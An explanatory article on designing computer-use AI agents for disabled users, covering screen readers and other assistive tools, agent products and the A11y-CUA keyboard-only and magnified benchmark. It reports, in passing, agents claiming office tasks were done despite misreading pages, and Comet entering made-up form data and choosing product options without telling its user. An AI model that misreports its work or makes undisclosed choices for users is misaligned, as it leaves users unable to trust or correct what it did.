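# Should AI agents be designed for users with disabilities as a distinct target?

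## How disabled people and AI agents operate a computer

Assistive technology is the hardware or software that a disabled person uses to operate a computer. A blind person may use a screen reader, which turns an interface into speech or braille one item at a time, and someone who cannot hold a mouse may use voice control or a switch. With these tools, the person still carries out every step. A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a request, such as filling in a form, by observing a computer's interface and issuing clicks, keystrokes or equivalent commands. Most agents work like a sighted person using a mouse, in a way that a sighted user can watch and correct. Whether companies should treat disabled users as a distinct design target for agents, with separate success criteria, tests and reported results, depends first on how people and agents each operate a computer.

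About 1.3 billion people, 16% of the world's population, have a significant disability, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Disability* (2023). Many of them use no assistive technology. People who do use it run into problems online fairly often. For its *Assistive Technology Survey 2025*, the Australian accessibility consultancy Intopia asked 75 desktop screen reader users how often they meet problems that make an online task hard or impossible. Of these, 63% answered "sometimes", 19% "often" and 3% "always"; one person answered "never". The sample is small and comes from Australia and New Zealand, though "sometimes" was also the most common answer in nearly every other group of assistive-technology users. Most respondents liked their tools, and the barriers they described were mainly in the websites.

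### Screen readers, magnifiers, voice control and switches

JAWS and NVDA, both Windows programs, are the most common screen readers on desktop computers. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), 55% of respondents named JAWS as their main screen reader and 33% named NVDA. Users usually control these programs from the keyboard. Tab moves to the next control, Shift+Tab moves to the previous one, Space or Enter activates the current one, and the arrow keys move through a menu. Tab stops only at interactive elements such as buttons, links and form fields, as Esri's *Keyboard navigation* explains, so someone using only Tab would skip every heading and paragraph. Screen readers therefore have commands that list a page's headings or links, which *Interaction*, a guide from the web standards body W3C, describes as a way to get an overview. On a long page, 68% of WebAIM's respondents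 go to the headings first.

Blind people use computers in different ways. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie et al., 2026) recorded eight sighted and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks on Windows laptops. Some screen-reader users "walked" through an interface with Tab and the arrow keys. Others jumped to a target with shortcuts such as Ctrl+F, or went through menus opened with the Alt and Windows keys. On one web task, a participant who searched took 64 actions and 237 seconds, pausing at each step to listen, while one who walked took 77 actions and 77 seconds.

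A screen magnifier enlarges part of the display and pushes the rest out of view, so the person has to pan to find things. Complaints collected by Intopia included "constant panning" and loss of context. People rarely rely on the magnifier alone. In the survey, 85% of desktop magnifier users also enlarged text or zoomed, and 78% used high contrast or dark mode. Not everyone with low vision uses a magnifier. Of the 36 respondents with low vision, 42% used one on a desktop and 39% used a screen reader.

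People who use voice control dictate text and give commands aloud. In the video that accompanies W3C's *Input*, a man finishes an email and says "send email", which works only if the button's name in the code matches its label on the screen. In Intopia's survey, people with physical disabilities used speech recognition most (27%). It was also the least-liked tool. Only 43% of the 23 people who rated it on Windows were satisfied, and several respondents complained that it handled Australian and New Zealand accents badly.

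A switch may be a single key or a tube that responds to a sip or a puff of air. W3C's *Tools and Techniques* lists switches among the tools for people who cannot use a keyboard or mouse. Since one switch gives only one signal, the software usually highlights the controls in turn, and the person activates the switch when the highlight reaches the right one. Choosing the tenth control can therefore mean waiting while the highlight passes the first nine. Switches and other alternative input devices are rare in the survey data (6% of Intopia's desktop assistive-technology users), and Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues recorded nobody who used a switch or voice control.

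Some disabled people need no special tool and depend on the design of the page. W3C's guides mention people who turn on captions and people with cognitive and learning disabilities, who rely on clear layout, predictable labels and enough time. One person may need several of these at once, since 49% of Intopia's disabled respondents reported two or more conditions.

### Changing a video's speed

"Play the video in 1.5x speed" is one of the 60 tasks in the A11y-CUA recordings. In a typical web player, a mouse user would move the pointer over the picture to bring up a row of controls. The user would then spot the gear icon, click it, click "Playback speed", click "1.5" and see the menu close. This takes a few clicks and a few glances, and the glances let the user ignore every other control in the row.

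A screen-reader user has to find the same gear by listening. Pausing the video first helps, because its soundtrack and the screen reader's speech come out of the same speakers. The person then presses Tab repeatedly, hearing "Play, button", then "Mute, button", and so on until the screen reader speaks "Settings, button, collapsed". Space opens the menu, and the down arrow moves through "Quality" and "Subtitles" to "Playback speed, normal". Enter opens a second menu, where the person arrows to "1.5" and presses Enter again. The person may then reopen the menu to check that the speed changed. Blind participants in the study habitually made this kind of check. They waited for the speech to finish and repeated an action to confirm its result, which is one reason they took longer than the sighted participants.

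The other tools require effort at different steps. A magnifier user looking at the middle of the picture may have to pan to the corner to find the gear, then pan again if the menu opens outside the enlarged area. A voice-control user can say "click settings" and skip the row of buttons, if the command matches the button's name in the code. A switch user has to wait once for the gear and again in each menu.

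### The accessibility tree

When a screen reader says "Settings" for a gear icon, it gets the word from the accessibility tree, not the picture. The tree is a structured list of an interface's elements that software exposes to assistive technology. MDN's *Accessibility tree*, an entry in a reference work for web developers, explains how a browser builds one. The browser first converts the page's code into the DOM, an internal model of every element and piece of text. From the DOM it builds the accessibility tree, in which an element can have a role (what kind of thing it is), a name, a description and a state, such as checked or collapsed. The operating system's accessibility interfaces then pass this information to the screen reader. According to W3C's *Core Accessibility API Mappings 1.2* (2022), they can also carry events, such as a change of text, and the actions that a user might take.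 Desktop programs expose the same kind of tree.

A developer could code two versions of the gear button. The first uses the standard button element, gives it the invisible text label "Settings" and marks the menu as closed. The second is the same but without the label. The two buttons look identical on the screen.

| | Button with a name | Same button without a name |
|---|---|---|
| Role | button | button |
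| Name | Settings | (none) |
| State | collapsed | collapsed |
| A screen reader speaks | "Settings, button, collapsed" | "button, collapsed" |

The exact wording varies by screen reader. For a plain "OK" button, W3C's *Important Terms* (2014) gives "push-button OK" and "OK button" as possible announcements. When the person opens the menu, the page's code should change the state to expanded, which the screen reader can also announce.

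A person can still reach the button without a name with Tab and press it, but can't tell beforehand whether it opens the settings, shares the video or closes the player. Pressing it to find out is tolerable in a video player but much less so on a banking page. The command "click settings" doesn't work without the name either, so a voice-control user has to use a workaround, such as numbers laid over every control. Missing or poor labels, including "unlabelled buttons", were a barrier for 22% of Intopia's respondents.

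### How a computer-use agent works

In WebAIM's survey of screen-reader users, 41% said they commonly use AI for guidance in an online task. They still carry out the steps themselves, whereas a computer-use agent would do that for them.

An AI agent operates a computer in a loop. Software gives the AI model an observation of the interface, often a screenshot. The model compares it with the request, plans one or more steps and issues an action. The software carries out the action and returns a new observation. This repeats until the model judges the task finished or reaches a limit. In their standard setup, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues told the agent to outline a plan of one to three steps, take a screenshot, perform one action and then take another screenshot, for up to 50 steps. An agent asked to speed up a video would find the gear icon in the first screenshot and click at its coordinates.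 The next screenshot would show an open menu, and the agent would click "Playback speed". If the player had hidden its controls, the first screenshot would not show the gear, and the agent would have to work out that moving the pointer brings the controls back.

Agents differ in what they observe. Some work from screenshots and respond with a position on the screen. Others read the accessibility tree or the page's code as text, such as "button, Settings, collapsed", and can select an element without locating it in an image. Some use both, which lets them match an icon to its name in the code but gives them more to process at every step.

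These choices determine which faults in a page matter to the agent. An agent that sees the screen can usually cope with an unnamed gear icon, because the model recognises the picture. An agent that has only the accessibility tree gets "button" and is as stuck as a person using a screen reader. Working from screenshots also causes errors, because the model has to read every number off an image. Even so, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reports in *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) that the best agents scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. They lost points mostly by misreading the page, and usually reported the work as done anyway. With code tools instead of the browser, the top models scored about two points higher at a half to a third of the cost, so a capable agent may not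 need the visible interface.

An agent that works from pixels can get through a page full of buttons that have no labels for a screen reader, so its score is not evidence that a blind person could take over partway through a task. Its developers also have less reason than one might hope to press websites for better structure.

### Agent products in late 2026

The products change quickly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a separate browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025 and set 9 August 2026 as its shutdown date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026). The same article described Comet, a rival browser from the AI search company Perplexity, as losing momentum. OpenAI moved Atlas's agent features into the ChatGPT desktop app and an extension for Google's Chrome browser, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major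 Changes* (2026). *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the extension has had two modes since 15 October 2026: Chat, which can read the user's open tabs, and Work, which can also click and type in them. One of OpenAI's sample requests has ChatGPT fill out a registration form and stop before submitting it.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's main agent for office work, can run in a Chrome sidebar (Washenko, 2026, *Claude Cowork can now run in a Chrome sidebar*). Its desktop app also has a built-in browser, which is separate from the user's own tabs and logins, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*. Cowork and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can also operate other programs in the background while the user keeps working. If Claude needs the keyboard, it waits until the user stops typing (Gangwar, 2026,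 *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously*). That rule suits people who type in bursts and read by sight, but screen-reader users also read with the keyboard, so when they stop pressing keys they may only be listening.

Google builds its Gemini assistant into Chrome. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also count Microsoft's Copilot, Google DeepMind's Project Astra and OpenAI's Operator (a forerunner of the current ChatGPT tools) as computer-use agents. The stronger of the two models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025 and is well behind the models in the office tests.

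## Four things an accessible agent can mean

A screen-reader user choosing among these products needs more than one thing from an agent. In a post to an NVDA mailing list, Shah (2026), in *Accessible AI agent*, asked about Claude Cowork, Microsoft Copilot and others, hoping to find one "both capable and usable for us". An agent can be capable without being usable, and each word covers more than one requirement. People who call an agent accessible may mean any of four properties:

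- Accessible controls: the agent's own buttons, menus and messages work with assistive technology.
- Task access: the agent carries out tasks on interfaces that its user finds hard or impossible to use.
- Session sharing: the agent and a person using assistive technology can work in one session and hand over to each other, with the person's keyboard focus, zoom and screen-reader state intact.
- Suitable decisions: the agent asks, warns or stops at moments that suit a user who cannot check its work by looking.

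### Starting the agent and getting a task done

Poor controls can keep someone from starting the agent. On AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, Darren12 (2026) reported in July that users of the NVDA screen reader could no longer reliably choose Agent Mode on ChatGPT's website. NVDA announced the menu's options more like static text than controls, and pressing Enter or Space on one often turned on the microphone. Several people confirmed the fault and got around it by having NVDA simulate a mouse click. That workaround failed in the Windows app, where the options did not appear at all.

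Similar products can differ a lot here. When a reviewer first opened Atlas, OpenAI's now discontinued browser, Apple's screen reader VoiceOver announced "Aura/Onboarding/background image", according to iAccessibility's *Accessibility Review of OpenAI's New Atlas Browser on Mac*. Double Tap's *ChatGPT Atlas Accessibility* called Atlas virtually unusable with a screen reader and its rival Comet more promising. The user who opened the AppleVis thread *Chat GPT Atlas* (2025) also struggled to sign in, but then guessed that the browser itself was about as accessible as Chrome.

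Task access makes blind users enthusiastic about agents. In *Holy Mary mother of everything!*, Stephen (2025) described having ChatGPT's agent build a website in Wix, a visual design tool. Over about six hours, it wrote the text, made and placed images, uploaded audio files and changed fonts and layout. Stephen concluded that an agent could make nearly any web design platform usable for a blind person. The agent gave Stephen access to the task, but Stephen still relied on a sighted spouse to check the site.

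A developer can add accessible controls without changing anything else about an agent. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, built OLLA, a screen-reader-friendly layer over existing agents. It opens from any program with a keyboard shortcut and gives audio feedback after each action and again at the end. The underlying model plans and acts as it did before. Eight blind people used OLLA for three weeks. They could follow what the agent was doing, but one still wanted it "to ask me before clicking something important".

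### Sharing a session

In the same AppleVis thread where Stephen praised the agent, a user called Tara reported being unable to use it. ChatGPT's agent ran in a virtual browser, which the user could take over to log in or tick a box the agent would not tick. Tara tried the screen readers JAWS and NVDA, and the text recognition in both, but could not reach anything in that browser. Another commenter suspected that Stephen's tasks had never required taking over the browser. Blind users who could not take it over had to type their passwords into the chat for the agent to use, which some refused to do.

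An agent that shares a desktop with the user can also interfere with the user's assistive technology. NVDA has a browse mode, in which single letters are commands (H jumps to the next heading), and a focus mode, in which letters go into the current field. If an agent clicks in a text box, NVDA may switch to focus mode, and a user who presses H to find a heading then types an "h" into the form. Magnifiers commonly follow the mouse pointer, so an agent that moves the pointer to the far corner moves the enlarged view too. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues therefore propose three basic accessibility checks for agents, one of which tests whether the agent preserves screen-reader mode and zoom. An agent that works in its own browser avoids the interference, but then the user needs an accessible way into that browser, which Tara lacked.

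### Deciding when to ask

An agent turns its user into a supervisor. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift in a study of 16 blind and low-vision programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Supervision takes little effort for someone who can glance at the screen. *Position* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most agents are built on the assumption that users can do this, and that better interfaces alone will not fix the problem. It proposes "accessibility alignment", meaning that an agent's goals, behaviour and evaluation should fit the abilities and risks of its disabled users. The paper covers only blind and visually impaired people.

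One of their examples of failure is an agent that books a ride to an unverified address without confirming it. An agent that asks needless questions during a low-risk task also fails by their standard, so more caution is not always better. If a medicine label is blurred, they want the agent to request another picture or refer the user to a pharmacist instead of reading out a plausible dose. Confidently reading out a wrong dose would be a silent failure, an error that the agent does not report and the user cannot easily notice.

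Hu and colleagues support their case with 778 assistance tasks drawn from 417 publications. The catalogue is good evidence of what researchers think blind people need help with, but it does not measure how often current agents fail. Only 100 of the tasks concern web pages, apps and other interactive digital material.

*"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (Colazzo and Anzillotti, 2026) is a small case study of an engineer with very low vision using the browser agent Comet by voice. He could start voice mode with a keyboard shortcut and hear a sound when it was listening, so those controls worked. But Comet entered made-up data in a public-administration form without asking him, and on a shopping site it picked a product option for him without mentioning that there was a choice. He still liked the conversation and was optimistic about the technology. One expert's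 session cannot show how common such errors are, but it shows that an agent can be pleasant to talk to and still make choices that its user would want to know about.

### Hard cases

Suppose an agent uses the mouse to buy the right item while its blind owner hears nothing. The owner has task access. Using the mouse is not a problem in itself, since the agent doesn't need to navigate by keyboard, and Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues accept that an agent working in its own way may be the fastest option when it needs no supervision. The silence, however, is a failure of the controls. It also leaves the owner unable to judge the agent's decisions, because buying the wrong item would have been just as silent. Colazzo and Anzillotti's participant had a milder version of this problem when Comet made no sound during a long wait. He worked out that it was still busy from a coloured animation he could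 just make out and from knowing that such systems can take a while.

A panel that works entirely from the keyboard but doesn't report what the agent did is harder to judge. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), W3C's standard for accessible web content, treat operation and feedback separately. *TaskAudit* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) matches controls that a screen reader cannot reach or activate to the guideline on keyboard access, and it matches missing or uninformative feedback mainly to the guideline on status messages. The panel passes on keyboard access. If it displays "Order placed" without exposing the message to screen readers, it fails on status messages. But that guideline covers only messages that a page displays, so a panel that displays no status message might pass, and so might one that announces "Done" without naming the item. A panel can therefore meet the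 guidelines without telling the user what the agent did.

Screen-reader users also differ in how much speech they want. In March 2026, ChatGPT's website stopped reading its answers aloud automatically and announced "Response complete" instead. PaulMartz (2026), in *Changes to ChatGPT on MacOS*, called that month's series of changes "a train wreck". Another screen-reader user in the thread did not mind losing the automatic reading because they had always silenced it.

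A voice-only agent could suit the engineer who used Comet but shut out someone who stutters. If the software treats a pause as the end of a request, it will cut that person off mid-sentence. The nearest evidence is *AdaptType* (2026), a study of text entry in virtual reality by people with upper-body motor impairments, though it did not address stuttering. Voice was one of the fastest methods for entering text, but it had the highest error rate when participants had to correct existing errors, and it was especially inaccurate for some of them. With voice alone, every confirmation that protects a blind user is also another sentence that a person who stutters has to say. Letting people type as well would remove much of the difficulty.

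The last case is a user with a tremor who sees everything the agent does but for whom each correction takes a lot of effort. The definition of suitable decisions given above leaves this person out, because they can easily check the agent's work by eye. Research on AI communication aids suggests why leaving them out is a mistake. *It's Complicated* (2026) discusses people who compose text with switches or eye gaze. Correcting errors can take up much of their time, and a large wrong prediction can take more effort to fix than the right ones save. These aids are not computer-use agents, and a tremor is not the same as using a switch, but correcting an agent's mistakes poses the same problem.

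A simple rule shows why an agent should ask some users more questions than others. Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, C the burden of correcting it and q the burden of answering a question. If the answer always settles the matter, the agent should ask when p × C is greater than q. Say a practised mouse user needs 2 seconds to answer and 10 to fix a mistake. The agent should then ask when it is more than 20% likely to be wrong. If a person with a tremor needs 5 seconds to answer and 100 to fix the mistake, the threshold falls to 5%. These figures are invented, but the threshold will differ between any users whose ratios of q to C differ. For a blind user, C also includes the harm from an error that goes unnoticed. Someone who stutters and can only use voice has a higher q, so the agent should ask less.

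So suitable decisions should mean decisions that suit a user for whom checking, correcting or answering the agent takes more time or effort than usual. On that definition, disabled users are not one target, because a single "accessible mode" that asks about everything would help some of them and tire out others.

### Three strengths of a distinct target

Calls to design agents for disabled users differ in how much they require of a company. The weakest version is inclusion in general testing, in which disabled people take part in the ordinary trials and the company publishes one overall result. Colazzo and Anzillotti lean this way, expecting inclusive design to benefit everyone because users of any ability can lose control of an agent. But an average can hide a small group's poor results. If 5% of testers use screen readers and succeed at 40% of tasks, while the others succeed at 90%, the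 overall score is still 87.5%. Inclusion alone does not make disabled users a distinct design target, because the company neither sets criteria for them nor reports their results separately.

A stronger version gives them both, though everyone may still use the same product. Hu and colleagues would judge a walking-navigation agent by how often it gives unsafe instructions and how well it recovers from errors, instead of by route length and travel time. For computer-use agents, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues recommend reporting, for each task under each test condition, the assistive technology's settings, whether the agent succeeded, its actions and time, and its errors by type. They distinguish failing to perceive something, losing track of the task and carrying out an action badly. A company that published such results would have to disclose how much worse its agent did for one group.

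The most visible version is a separate product or mode. OLLA, for example, gives blind users their own way to use the agent, but the agent's decisions are the same as for anyone else. A company could ship a screen-reader mode like this and never measure whether its users succeed. Publishing separate results for screen-reader users, even without a special mode, would for most purposes be a more serious commitment.

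### Agents that imitate disabled users

Developers also use agents to test their own websites and apps, with the agent standing in for a disabled user. *UXAgent* (2025), for example, gives agents invented personas and has them try a web design before real people do. These agents need different standards from an assistant. An assistant helps its user by getting past an unlabelled button, but if a simulated screen-reader user gets past it by looking at the page, the test misses the fault it was meant to find.

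A persona alone is weak evidence of how accessible an interface is. *ScreenAudit* (2025) notes that a language model can guess how people with different abilities would fare with an interface, but that guessing doesn't test what happens with a screen reader, eye tracking or a switch. *Bridging the Interpretation Gap in Accessibility Testing* (2026) adds that most simulated users imitate general behaviour, such as responses to recommendations, and leave out the physical difficulty and frustration of using a faulty interface.

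TaskAudit, by Zhong and colleagues, tests mobile apps. It generates tasks from a screenshot of each screen, has agents attempt them using only screen-reader output, and then checks the record for errors. On 54 app screens, it found 48 of 78 errors that show up only when someone uses the app, such as a menu that opens without any announcement. Existing checkers found between 4 and 20. The system ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, so a current version might well do better.

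Even a much better version would not settle whether an app is accessible. In *AI can operate a screen reader. What does that actually test?*, the accessibility consultant Steenhout (2026) argues that a passed test shows only that one agent completed one route with one setup. The agent knows the goal in advance and may read the page's structure directly, whereas a person has to find the route by listening, remember where they are and notice whether each step worked. People also take different routes. In WebAIM's survey, 72% of advanced screen-reader users would start with the headings on a long page, but only 41% of beginners would. A failed test needs checking too, because the agent may have overlooked a command that any regular user knows. Steenhout would use such tests to find things worth investigating, and TaskAudit's results support that use.

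The other objection is to simulating disability at all. Critics cited by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues argue that simulations reinforce stereotypes, trivialise disabled people's experience, misrepresent disability and push disabled people out of the design process. The researchers accept these criticisms and defend simulation only for early design work, when involving disabled people directly is not feasible. That condition is easy to abuse, since "not feasible" may just mean that nobody budgeted for it. Steenhout advises teams with little money to fix what the tools can find, then pay disabled testers to try the tasks where failure is most serious, such as signing in or making a payment.

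Researchers also restrict agents to study the agents themselves. An ability condition is a test setting that limits what an agent can see or do, for example by taking away the mouse, to approximate how some disabled people use a computer. The score measures only how well the agent performs under that limit. A blind person could do much better or worse, with or without the agent's help.

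## Agent performance under keyboard-only and magnified conditions

The main test of agents under keyboard-only and magnified conditions is the A11y-CUA study, which Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues presented in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They recorded people doing 60 everyday tasks, then gave the same tasks to two AI models. The better model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 78% of the tasks in its normal setup, 42% when it could use only the keyboard and 28% when it saw a magnified part of the screen. However, the two restricted setups resemble a disabled person's computer use less closely than one might expect from their names.

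### The participants, tasks and recordings

Eight of the 16 participants were sighted, and the other eight had used screen readers for 14 years on average. The paper lists four of the screen reader users as completely blind and the other four as having conditions such as glaucoma or retinitis pigmentosa. One also used a magnifier, but nobody in this group used the mouse, so the study has no recordings of a person who works mainly by magnification. The study was not designed to cover motor, speech, hearing or cognitive disabilities.

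Everyone attempted the same 60 tasks on Windows laptops, with 12 tasks in each of five categories: web browsing, system operations, document editing, media, and workflows that involve several programs. The researchers adapted 15 tasks from OSWorld, a widely used benchmark for computer-use agents, and took the others from help articles and forums. One short task was to turn on Bluetooth, and one of the longest was to record the screen while doing two sums in the calculator, then put the recording into a PowerPoint slide. Each task had an end state that a person could check. Participants could look up instructions online, and the researchers stopped an attempt after about eight minutes.

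A background program recorded the screen, the computer's audio, every key press and mouse action, the active window and periodic copies of the accessibility tree. A Chrome extension saved the code and accessibility tree of each page opened. Once a second, the program checked whether a screen reader, magnifier or high-contrast mode was on. All the data shares one timeline, so other researchers can find out what the screen reader was saying when a participant pressed a key. The researchers released the recorder and the data, which covers 40.4 hours and 158,325 events.

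### How the people did

The sighted participants completed 99% of their tasks and took 92 seconds on average. The blind and low-vision participants completed 85% and took 211 seconds. The two groups worked at nearly the same pace, at 0.79 and 0.85 actions a second, but the blind and low-vision participants needed 179 key presses per task, compared with 73 mouse and keyboard actions for the sighted participants. Tab and the arrow keys made up 72% of the 179 key presses.

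Most of the extra effort for blind participants goes into navigation. In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) went back to the recordings of 30 of the tasks and labelled each action by its purpose. Blind participants needed 9.7 actions each time they navigated to something, while sighted participants needed 1.3. Both groups needed about the same number of actions to select an item or type text.

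Some of the difference in time may come from the setup. All the blind and low-vision participants operated the researchers' laptops remotely, while five of the eight sighted participants sat at the machine. The researchers had checked beforehand that the delay from the remote connection made no meaningful difference, but two blind or low-vision participants had to use standard shortcuts because their custom ones did not work on the researchers' laptops.

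Blind and low-vision participants failed 33 of their 96 attempts at workflow tasks. Eight of those failures came from a single task, which asked participants to select part of the screen and record it. Sighted participants dragged a rectangle with the mouse. The keyboard method needs complicated shortcuts that the eight blind and low-vision participants did not know, and all of them failed.

Within each group, people used very different methods. On one Word task, a blind participant pressed 448 keys and shortcuts, 210 of them with Ctrl, and took 245 seconds, while another finished with 39 actions in 79 seconds. Shortcuts were not always better. When the task was to copy the text out of a screenshot, one participant relied on Ctrl shortcuts and failed after 311 seconds, while another moved through the interface step by step and succeeded in 450 seconds. Among sighted participants asked to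 put a frying pan in a Walmart shopping cart, one typed a search and needed 40 actions, while another scrolled around and needed 291. An agent that imitated the average blind participant would therefore not match how any particular blind person works.

Blind and low-vision participants both habitually checked before committing to a step, including by listening for messages such as "Saved" or "Added to cart". The researchers saw fewer premature or incorrect actions as a result.

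### The three agent conditions

The researchers gave each model the same background and instructions as the participants. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it was then the best general-purpose model on OSWorld, and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as a strong open-weight alternative. Each model worked in three setups:

- Default: the agent saw the whole desktop at normal size and could use the mouse and keyboard, for up to 50 steps.
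- Keyboard only: the agent saw the whole desktop but could not point, click, drag or scroll with a mouse. The NVDA screen reader was running, and the prompt told the agent that it was working for a blind user. It had up to 100 steps.
- Magnified: the agent could use the mouse and keyboard but saw only part of the desktop, at 150%. The prompt told it to move the view by pushing the pointer to the edge, by using the keyboard or by sweeping the desktop in a grid. It also had up to 100 steps.

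At 150%, which the researchers call minimal magnification, a full-screen magnifier shows two-thirds of the screen's width and height, or 44% of its area.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% interval | Average time | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 47 of 60 (78.3%) | 66–87% | 325 seconds | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Keyboard only | 25 of 60 (41.7%) | 30–54% | 651 seconds | 0 of 60 |
| Magnified | 17 of 60 (28.3%) | 19–41% | 1,072 seconds | 0 of 60 |

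The restricted agents did worse even with twice as many steps. They also took longer than the time the researchers allowed people, as the keyboard-only agent averaged almost 11 minutes a task and the magnified agent almost 18.

The intervals, calculated here from the counts, give the range of underlying success rates reasonably consistent with each result if the 60 tasks were a random sample of similar ones. They don't account for variation between repeated runs, because the paper reports only one outcome for each task and condition. Repeats would have been expensive, since the Claude runs cost $3,060, or about $17 an attempt.

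Chance is a poor explanation for the drop from 47 to 25 completed tasks. The comparison would be least certain if the keyboard-only agent had completed all 13 tasks that the default agent failed. Even then, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 500 such studies. The smaller difference between the keyboard-only and magnified agents could well be due to chance.

Qwen3-VL's scores of zero under both conditions are weak evidence of how hard those conditions are. With the keyboard only, it kept pressing Alt+Tab to look for a program and never found it. Under magnification, it calculated positions as if it could see the full screen, so its clicks landed in the wrong places. One recurring mistake like these can cause failure on all 60 tasks, and a developer might be able to fix it without making the model more capable. The model also scored only 20% under default conditions,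 so its score had little room to drop.

### Results by type of task

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, losing the mouse made very different amounts of difference from one category to another.

| Category | Blind and low-vision participants | Default agent | Keyboard-only agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| System operations | 94% | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Web browsing | 93% | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Document editing | 88% | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
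| Media | 83% | 10 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Workflow | 66% | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Agent performance on document editing hardly changed, but the number of media tasks completed fell from 10 of 12 to 1. The media tasks included changing a video's speed, muting it and flipping a photo. Blind and low-vision participants completed 83% of them using the keyboard, so they were possible that way. With only 12 tasks in a category, a difference of one or two isn't meaningful, but a drop this large is hard to dismiss.

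Even the default agent was slower than the blind and low-vision participants and completed fewer tasks overall, beating them only on system operations. People who already knew how to do these tasks with a screen reader could use the 2025 agent to avoid the work, but it was no faster or more reliable than doing the tasks themselves.

The paper gives conflicting figures for several results. It reports the default agent's success rate as both 58.33% and 33.33% on workflow tasks, and as both 66.66% and 83.33% on media tasks. Only 58.33% for workflow and 83.33% for media add up to 47 tasks, so the table above uses those figures. For document editing, it reports blind and low-vision participants' success rate as both 87.5% and 58.3%. Only 87.5% fits their overall success rate, which the paper gives as 84.6%, 85% or 86.9% on different pages.

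The conflict over the magnified agent's success rate is more serious. The abstract and main results table give 28.3%, or 17 tasks. According to the text, the agent completed only one web task and one workflow task, which would be 3%. Magnification clearly hurt the agent on either figure, but the exact size of the drop is unreliable until the researchers correct the paper or someone recounts the successes in the released recordings.

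### Where the agents went wrong

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues sorted the problems they saw in the recordings into three gaps. In a perception gap, the agent lacks a signal that a person would have. A screen reader announces a dialog box when it opens, but the keyboard-only agent got no such signal and often mistimed its actions around dialogs and status changes. The control that the magnified agent needed was often just out of view.

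A cognitive gap means the agent loses track of the task or of where it is. Both restricted agents often searched for a document, found it and stopped without completing the rest of the task. The magnified agent sometimes got stuck on one enlarged area because it could not work out which way to move the view.

An action gap means the agent carries out a sensible step badly. In one case, the magnified agent already had the right folder open but still typed its location into the address bar, failed to complete the move and gave up.

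These categories overlap. An agent that types into the wrong window may have missed the change of window, forgotten which program it was using or pressed the wrong keys. The researchers do not count the errors in each category, so it is unclear which gap hurt performance most. They suggest replaying identical plans with and without the assistive technology's signals to separate the causes.

All three versions of the Claude agent sometimes completed every step except the last, such as choosing to export a PDF without clicking "Save". This failure was common and unrelated to the restrictions. Blind and low-vision participants routinely listened for "Saved", which would catch the mistake, but the agents mostly did not check that the task was complete.

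The keyboard-only agent also recovered badly from mistakes. When people selected the wrong item, they usually selected the right one and carried on, but the agent often went back and repeated a long sequence of keys or started again. For tasks such as compressing a folder or converting a file, it also tended to type a long command instead of finding the item and choosing from a menu. This may be the quickest way to finish the job if the command works, but a user who takes over halfway may have no idea what the agent was doing.

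In the later reanalysis, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues compared the agents' methods with people's. In broad terms, such as when it opened, searched or edited something, the keyboard-only agent resembled the blind participants almost as much as they resembled one another. But it used 102 distinct keys and shortcuts, compared with 225 for the blind participants as a group, and it rarely looked for help or closed windows it no longer needed. Because it could not hear the screen reader, it had no reason to silence it and almost never did, while blind participants did so about three times in every 100 actions.

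Using methods similar to people's did not guarantee success. In the reanalysis, about 77% of the keyboard-only agent's recordings ended with it pursuing the same goal as most people, but it had completed only 42% of the full set of tasks. An AI model assigned most of the labels in the reanalysis, and its labels matched a human's on 77% to 87% of actions, depending on the type of label, so small differences in the results are weak evidence.

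### What the conditions leave out

The researchers call their keyboard-only setup "Screen-Reader-CUA", but the name is misleading. The agent worked from screenshots of the whole desktop and received neither the screen reader's speech nor the accessibility tree. A blind person using a screen reader hears each item described and cannot see the screen. The agent's situation was closer to that of a sighted person who cannot use a mouse, perhaps because of a tremor. We can learn little about that person from the test either, because nothing in it made key presses slow, tiring or prone to error.

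Running the NVDA screen reader may have made the keyboard harder for the agent to use. A person hears when NVDA switches between browse mode and focus mode, but the agent got no such signal, so it may have faced the screen reader's complications without benefiting from it. The prompt and the step limit also differed from the default setup. The drop in performance therefore reflects all of these changes, not just the loss of the mouse.

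The researchers gave the keyboard-only agent a list of useful shortcuts for each task and report a "small improvement in success (16.66%)". If that means percentage points, the agent completed ten more of the 60 tasks, which is not a small improvement. The appendix that the paper cites for details is missing.

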